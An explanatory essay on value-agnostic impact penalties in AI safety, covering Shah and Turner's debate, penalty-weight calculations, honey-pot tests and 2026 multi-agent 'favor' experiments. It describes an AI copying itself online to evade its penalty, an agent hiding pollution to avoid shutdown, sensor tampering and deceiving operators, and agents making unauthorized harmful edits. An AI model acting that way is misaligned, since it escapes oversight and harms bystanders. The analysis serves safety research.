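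Large language models have made it easier to put human judgment into a penalty. In Overman and Bayati's 2026 experiment, the penalty was the difference between a smaller model's suspicion ratings for a proposed software patch and for the baseline patch. "Suspicious" is a value-laden idea, and the researchers didn't have to define it because the smaller model had learned it in training. This is the sort of easily obtained human input that Krakovna's position calls for. But Anthropic trained both the model that wrote the patches and the model that rated them. If both models miss the same flaws, the penalty for those flaws will be low. Turner wanted a value-agnostic measure in order to avoid this kind of joint failure.

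## What a value-agnostic penalty can deliver

In 2018, while discussing Turner's first proposals, Shah named three things people want from an impact measure: it should not depend on human values, it should rule out every catastrophic plan, and it should leave the agent able to do something useful. He believes no measure can do all three.

Any two of safety, usefulness and value-agnosticism are possible together, at least in principle. With no penalty, the agent is useful and nobody has to describe human values, but nothing prevents a catastrophe. With an enormous penalty on every action, the agent is safe but idle. A measure containing a complete account of human values could allow every useful plan and forbid every catastrophic one.

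Shah offered this as a belief. "I certainly haven't proven this claim," he wrote, adding that his argument wasn't strong enough to persuade everyone. When Turner objected, Shah made the claim more practical, saying that anyone who proposes an impact measure should explain why the argument doesn't apply to it.

### The AlphaGo argument

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 without harming anyone. Shah considers a world in which people valued human superiority at games very highly. AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe there, even though it would have made the same moves on the same computers.

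A value-agnostic measure gives AlphaGo the same number in both worlds, so it either permits a catastrophe in the imagined world or forbids a harmless program in the real one.

This shows that no value-agnostic measure can suit every set of values people might have had, but one might still suit the values they actually have. A designer could choose a measure because it fits those values, which takes some knowledge of human values at the design stage but none while the agent is running.

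Shah also thought that researchers were neglecting usefulness. Turner's 2018 list of desirable properties didn't require that the agent be able to do anything. Suppose the task reward can't exceed 1, and doing nothing earns 0. A measure that assigns an impact of 2 to everything except doing nothing will keep the agent idle forever. Shah argued that this measure had every property on the list except being a natural concept. Turner said he was thinking of adding a usefulness requirement.

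### Turner's replies

Turner answered that the AlphaGo example relied on particular values, and that the program itself had very little objective impact. He added that people who lose to a program can recover by switching it off. He challenged critics to describe a disaster on the scale of extinction that would have a low objective impact, and said he had yet to see an example.

One commenter described how an AI system might evade an impact penalty. The system puts a copy of itself on the internet without hindering its task. The copy's only goal is to keep the original's measured impact at zero, and it quietly takes over the universe using only resources that would otherwise go to waste, such as the light of distant stars. Turner replied that releasing the copy would change the resources available to an agent with almost any goal, so attainable utility preservation (AUP) would penalize it.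 This holds only if the auxiliary goals AUP uses to measure impact depend on the resources the copy takes.

Shah and Turner also disagreed about what a failure to find counterexamples proves. Turner distrusted claims of impossibility because earlier ones had discouraged work on problems that AUP then seemed to solve after one person's two months of work. Shah wanted an argument that covered all possible cases, because a highly capable system with the wrong goal would search for gaps in the measure much harder than the people in the discussion had, and would need to find only one.

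In *Towards a new impact measure* (2018), the post that introduced AUP, Turner expects an agent to take great care not to change the chance that people will shut it down.

Suppose an agent averages 0.8 on its auxiliary goals if it keeps running and 0 if someone shuts it down. If it does nothing, the chance of shutdown is 1%, so its expected average is 0.792. Dumping waste in a river would raise the chance to 30% and lower the average to 0.56, a change of 0.232. Moving some boxes would raise the chance to 1.5%, a change of 0.004. The measure penalizes the pollution far more, although nobody has told the agent that people dislike pollution. Turner suggests strengthening the effect by promising not to shut the agent down unless it behaves badly.

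The same calculation gives the agent a reason to hide what it does. If nobody will ever trace the waste, the chance of shutdown stays at 1% and this part of the penalty disappears. Turner acknowledged that the agent might still do small bad things when it was practically sure people wouldn't find out.

Shah also raised the opposite problem. Almost any action might make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, so a strict measure could forbid nearly everything. Turner agreed that this might happen. Approval also can't make the agent do good on a large scale. Shah said the agent couldn't stop an approaching asteroid, even if it knew that people wanted it to. The approval effect made him happier with AUP, but he thought it captured only part of what people want and depended heavily on the circumstances.

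Turner said that nobody had yet found a goal that an AUP agent couldn't pursue in some low-impact way, since AUP rules out only certain methods. In response, Shah considered the ordinary commercial task of designing a robot to care for elderly people. He tentatively predicted that AUP would either prevent an agent from producing the design or leave it enough freedom to cause a catastrophe in pursuit of some goal. One reason was that the design might help people build a dangerous AI system. No experiment has settled this. The AUP agents in SafeLife did useful work with fewer side effects, but they had no way to cause a catastrophe.

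Turner's later estimates suggest that he was more confident in the idea behind AUP than in the existence of a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe. At the end of his illustrated essays, he gave a 70% probability to the conjecture that badly chosen goals lead to catastrophe through power-seeking. If the conjecture is true, he thought it 85% likely that the idea behind AUP would prevent catastrophe. Together these imply a probability of about 60% that the conjecture is true and the idea works. He gave only a 25% probability that a simple formula exists.

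### When a safe penalty weight exists

An impact measure can fail even if it assigns more impact to every catastrophe than to any useful plan. Suppose an agent can do nothing, carry out a useful plan, or carry out a catastrophic one. The catastrophic plan earns a high task reward because the designer specified the task badly. The table gives two versions of the catastrophic plan, which differ only in how much impact the measure assigns to them.

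| Plan | Task reward | Impact | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 3 | Total at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful plan | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| Catastrophic plan, impact 30 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 10 | −20 |
| Catastrophic plan, impact 60 | 100 | 60 | 40 | −20 | −80 | −140 |

If the catastrophic plan has an impact of 30, no penalty weight λ makes the agent choose the useful plan. The useful plan beats doing nothing only if λ is below 10/4 = 2.5, and it beats the catastrophic plan only if λ is above 90/26, or about 3.46. The agent therefore causes the catastrophe if λ is below about 3.33 and does nothing if λ is higher.

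If the impact is 60, the useful plan scores higher than the catastrophic one once λ exceeds 90/56, or about 1.61. The agent then chooses the useful plan for any λ between 1.61 and 2.5.

To find the general condition, let the useful plan have reward u and impact i, and let the catastrophic plan have a larger reward U and a larger impact I. The useful plan wins if

(U − u)/(I − i) < λ < u/i

Such a λ exists only if the left-hand side is smaller than the right-hand side. Multiplying both by i(I − i) gives iU − iu < uI − iu. The term iu cancels, and dividing by iI leaves

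U/I < u/i

The useful plan must earn more reward per unit of impact than the catastrophic plan. Here the useful plan earns 2.5 points per unit. The catastrophic plan earns 3.33 if its impact is 30 and 1.67 if its impact is 60. The measure therefore has to assign the catastrophic plan an impact above 40, the point at which the two plans earn the same reward per unit.

Relative reachability can easily fail this condition because its deviation measure rises slowly as the damage grows. If a useful plan earns 10 points, breaks one vase and has a deviation of 0.5, it earns 20 points per unit of deviation. A catastrophe worth 100 points can have a deviation of at most 1, so it earns at least 100 points per unit.

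A designer can also meet the condition by limiting the reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed. If no plan can earn more than 12 points, the catastrophe with an impact of 30 earns at most 0.4 points per unit of impact. With any λ between about 0.08 and 2.5, the agent then chooses the useful plan. Setting the limit doesn't require a general account of human values, but someone has to decide how much success is enough.

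With more than three options, the condition is necessary but no longer sufficient. In Turner's example, mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and delivering newspapers pays $45 for four hours, or $11.25 an hour. Someone who values their time at $10 an hour should still mow the lawn, because the newspaper route pays only $25 more for three more hours.

Suppose the agent in the table could also do part of its job, for a reward of 6 and an impact of 1. It would prefer the full job to the partial one only if λ is below 4/3, but for any λ that low it prefers the catastrophic plan, even with an impact of 60. No λ now makes the agent do the full job, and for λ between about 1.59 and 6 it does the partial one.

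### Finding the weight

A designer usually doesn't know these numbers. Krakovna's procedure starts with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lowers it until the agent starts to act. If the catastrophic plan has an impact of 30, the procedure fails however small the reductions in λ are, because the first plan the agent carries out is the catastrophic one.

If the impact is 60, it matters how much the designer reduces λ at each step. A designer who starts at 6 and halves λ each time tries 6, 3 and 1.5. The agent does nothing at 3 and causes the catastrophe at 1.5, so halving skips the safe range. Reducing λ by 20% each time gives 6, 4.8, 3.84, 3.07 and 2.46, and at 2.46 the agent chooses the useful plan. In this example, reductions of less than about 36% cannot skip the safe range.

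Krakovna said on AXRP that designers would in practice probably tune λ in simulations similar to the agent's intended setting, though she didn't find this answer very satisfying. The simulation would also have to include the dangerous options. If a robot in a simulated kitchen has no way to reach the internet, the simulation can show whether it breaks dishes but not which λ would stop it from taking over other computers.

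Turner worked out how quickly a designer could safely lower λ, given some rough estimates. Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1, and doing nothing earns 0 and has no impact. Suppose also that a reasonable plan earns at least 0.3 and has impact i, while every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10i. The reasonable plan becomes better than doing nothing once λ falls below 0.3/i. No catastrophe can be better than doing nothing until λ falls below 0.1/i, a third of the reasonable plan's threshold. If the designer starts with λ high enough and never divides it by more than three, the agent will find something worth doing before any catastrophe becomes better than doing nothing.

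The guarantee depends on the factor of ten. Turner acknowledged that any argument for such a factor would be informal, but he thought estimating this ratio was better than hoping that a penalty was severe enough. The starting weight also has to be safe, because a large gap between reasonable and catastrophic plans doesn't help a designer who starts below it.

For the starting weight, Turner suggested using the impact of making one paperclip as a unit. The designer gives the agent a budget of N units, and the agent maximizes

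task reward − total impact/(N × impact of one paperclip)

Because the task reward can't exceed 1, a plan that exceeds the budget always scores below zero, and the agent prefers doing nothing to such a plan. If one paperclip has an impact of 0.001 and N is 50, the agent never chooses a plan with an expected impact above 0.05. The designer starts with a small N and raises it slowly.

In *Towards a new impact measure*, Turner credits Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, with pointing out that greedy designers could easily abuse this scheme. If an agent does useful work with a budget of 50, its owners may want to know what it could do with 60. Turner saw no reliable, automatic way to find the lowest budget that is both workable and safe without relying on human values. So even if the measure is value-agnostic, choosing λ depends on human values, because someone has to judge when the results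 are good enough to stop. Overman and Bayati's method adjusts λ automatically, but it relies on reports of losses, so it works only if people survive those losses to report them.

### A test with a tempting reward

Testing an impact measure on a powerful agent could be fatal if the measure doesn't work. *Impact measure testing with honey pots and myopia* proposes a test in which a faulty measure would lead to a clumsy failure that people could notice. The agent cares only about reward over the next few time steps. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers offer a huge reward for something with an obviously large impact, such as blowing up the moon. The agent receives its reward only if its measured impact is below 1.

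If the measure works, every way of blowing up the moon has an impact above the limit, and the agent doesn't try. If the measure has a gap, the agent may find a plan for blowing up the moon that has a low measured impact. The reward for success is a million, so even a plan with a two-in-a-million chance of working has an expected reward of 2, more than any ordinary plan can earn. A patient agent would wait for a better plan, but the short-sighted agent has no reason to. It tries a plan that will almost certainly fail, and its designers can see that the measure is faulty.

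This test requires a strict limit on impact. If the agent instead subtracted λ times the impact from its reward, a reward of a million could outweigh even an accurate penalty. The test can therefore reveal gaps in the measure, but not whether a designer has chosen λ well.

It also assumes that the agent's best chance of success doesn't jump from one in a million to 90% at once. The proposal suggests limiting how much the agent can observe at each step, so it can't learn too quickly.

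Commenters also pointed out that the agent might tamper with its sensors so that the moon appears to have blown up. This would earn the reward without much real impact, so strange behavior would not show that the measure was faulty. A plan could also have a tiny chance of destroying the moon and a 99% chance of killing everyone. A better measure might make the test more dangerous, because an agent would have to be more capable to find a gap in it. The proposal's author replied that a large enough reward would make the first attempt so unlikely to succeed that the agent would probably also fail at the earlier steps, such as deceiving its operators.

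One commenter suggested replacing the moon with a button that detonates a ton of TNT in a desert. Pressing the button is easy and faking the explosion is hard, so a press would show that the measure had failed to stop the agent. This test is much safer, but the meaning of its result depends on what the measure is supposed to count. An explosion in an empty desert may hardly change what anyone can achieve, so AUP could permit it and still do what Turner wants. If the agent leaves the button alone, the test shows only that the measure detects explosions, and the measure might still permit a quieter way of gaining power.

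Krakovna told AXRP that a measure that seems to work could give people a false sense of security. Designers might rely on it and leave out more useful safeguards.

### General use and restricted use

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and decision theory, pointed out in reply to Turner that even if the measure works and an agent with the penalty never causes a catastrophe, people might not want to use it for ordinary jobs. A penalty that stops only catastrophes may permit many lesser harms. Wei Dai distinguished AI systems that are safe for general use from those that are "safe enough to use for x-risk reduction," meaning reduction of the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

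Suppose an agent never causes a catastrophe, but each job carries a 10% chance of local damage costing $5 million, for an expected loss of $500,000. Using it to make a household gadget improvement worth $200,000 isn't worthwhile, but using it to prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill millions of people clearly is. Wei Dai's own examples of ordinary goals were inventing a better widget and making someone more successful in life.

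He added that researchers often don't make clear which standard they are aiming for, which can confuse people who work on strategy and policy. A company told that a penalty prevents catastrophe might assume it could sell the system as a household assistant.

A goal important enough to justify lesser harms often requires large effects, which a strict impact penalty would also prevent. The agent could not stop the pandemic, for example. Such an agent is best suited to jobs where it does little and people benefit a great deal, such as answering research questions. Turner hoped that low-impact methods, together with progress on other problems, would make useful technical oracles possible, and that these could help researchers solve the rest of AI alignment.

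He acknowledged that using the oracles would not, on a simple reading, be low-impact. If the measure counts what people do with an answer, a correct explanation of how to align AI receives an enormous penalty. A measure that counts only displaying text would penalize instructions for building a weapon as little as a recipe. There is no obvious way for a value-agnostic measure to permit the alignment explanation and forbid the weapon instructions. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner himself wrote that useful work may be much harder to get out of low-impact agents, and that a clean measure may be possible only for powerful agents.

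### What each purpose can expect

Shah's conflict affects some purposes more than others, because they don't all require the agent to be useful or the measure to stop every catastrophe. The table combines the main purposes with the practical uses in *four ways an impact measure could help alignment*. Its entries are for measures that aren't dominated by irrelevant details, such as the positions of air molecules.

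| Purpose | What a value-agnostic measure could provide | What it could not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent side effects of every size | A general reluctance to make unnecessary changes | Different treatment for similar physical changes that matter differently to people |
| Prevent catastrophes | A large penalty for plans that greatly increase the agent's power | Proof that every catastrophe has a high impact, or permission for very large benefits |
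| Restrain an agent that is still learning its objective | Caution while the agent knows little | Evidence about what people want, which should determine when λ falls |
| Protect people during tests | A λ high enough to block most plans | Evidence about what the agent will do without the penalty |
| Limit an agent to one task | A fixed limit on how much the agent changes | A judgment about how much change the task is worth |

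Testing avoids most of the conflict, because an agent that is only being tested doesn't have to do valuable work. But it must still act, because designers learn very little from an agent that does nothing.

If an agent is still learning its objective, the penalty protects less as λ falls, so the agent's understanding has to improve at least as quickly. In the example where the catastrophic plan has an impact of 60, the agent at λ = 2 prefers the useful plan as long as it values the catastrophe at less than 122 points. The limit is 66 points at λ = 1, 15.6 at λ = 0.1, and 10 with no penalty. If a designer lowers λ to 0.1 while the agent still values the catastrophe at 100 points, the agent will choose the catastrophic plan. A value-agnostic penalty doesn't tell the agent what people want, so the agent has to learn that from another source, such as instructions, feedback or the way people have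 arranged a room.

A value-agnostic measure works best for an agent with one limited task. The designers know what finishing the job means, so they can cap the reward, and they may be able to estimate the job's normal impact. If a cleaning robot needs an impact of about 4, they can give it a budget of 5. That budget would stop the robot from doing anything with an impact of 30, but might still let it throw away the wrong letter.

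A value-agnostic penalty is least suited to preventing side effects of every size. The measure would have to distinguish ordinary water from a husband's last bathwater, and a useful robot will often have to make changes that look equally large. A measure that includes some human preferences, which is Krakovna's more modest hope, suits this purpose better than one strictly independent of human values.

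### A penalty that names whose harm counts

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested what a penalty can do when researchers specify the harm directly. They gave two language-model agents separate tasks in a shared software project, with no shared reward. Each agent could edit only its own files. If it needed a change to the other's files, it was supposed to ask a reviewer, who approved only safe changes. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer became unavailable.

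The owner of a file could still make a requested change without review, which Choudhury and colleagues call a favor. They also built "trap" tasks, in which the obvious change would break an absent team's service. Every trap had a safe alternative that would help the requesting agent equally well. A favor counted as harmful if the absent team's tests failed and reversing the favor made them pass.

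The researchers then penalized favors that harmed the absent team. They also gave the agents automatic failure reports that either listed the files edited in the last round or identified the exact code responsible. They ran each condition 20 times with GPT-6-Luna, using ten trap tasks per run. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | Favors in 200 trap tasks | Harmful favors | Harmless favors | Requesting agent's success rate |
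|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 | 70.5% |
| Report listing edited files | 165 | 42 | 123 | 83.0% |
| Report identifying the code responsible | 174 | 36 | 138 | 83.5% |

The penalty reduced the harmful share of favors from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks with any favor from 77.5% to 70.5%. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that it made cooperation safer partly by reducing it. But the number of harmful favors fell by half while the number of harmless ones rose from 87 to 107, so the agents didn't reduce harm merely by helping less. The more detailed report did about as well at preventing harm and left the agents more willing to help.

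This penalty is not value-agnostic, because the researchers decided that the absent team's interests mattered and wrote tests to detect damage to them. The harmful change and the safe one both edit the owner's files, so a measure of how much had changed would have given little reason to prefer the safe one. Even with the penalty, 34 harmful favors remained, and the result comes from a single model. In the main experiments, which had no penalty, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in at most 1.4% of its favors on trap tasks.

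In a separate experiment with GPT-6-Luna, the researchers gave the agents a rule that didn't mention harm: edit only what your own task requires. In the comparison run without this rule, the agents did favors in 86% of tasks, and 44.7% of their favors on trap tasks were harmful. With the rule, they did no favors, so they caused no harm of this kind. The owners completed all their tasks, but the agents that needed help completed none.
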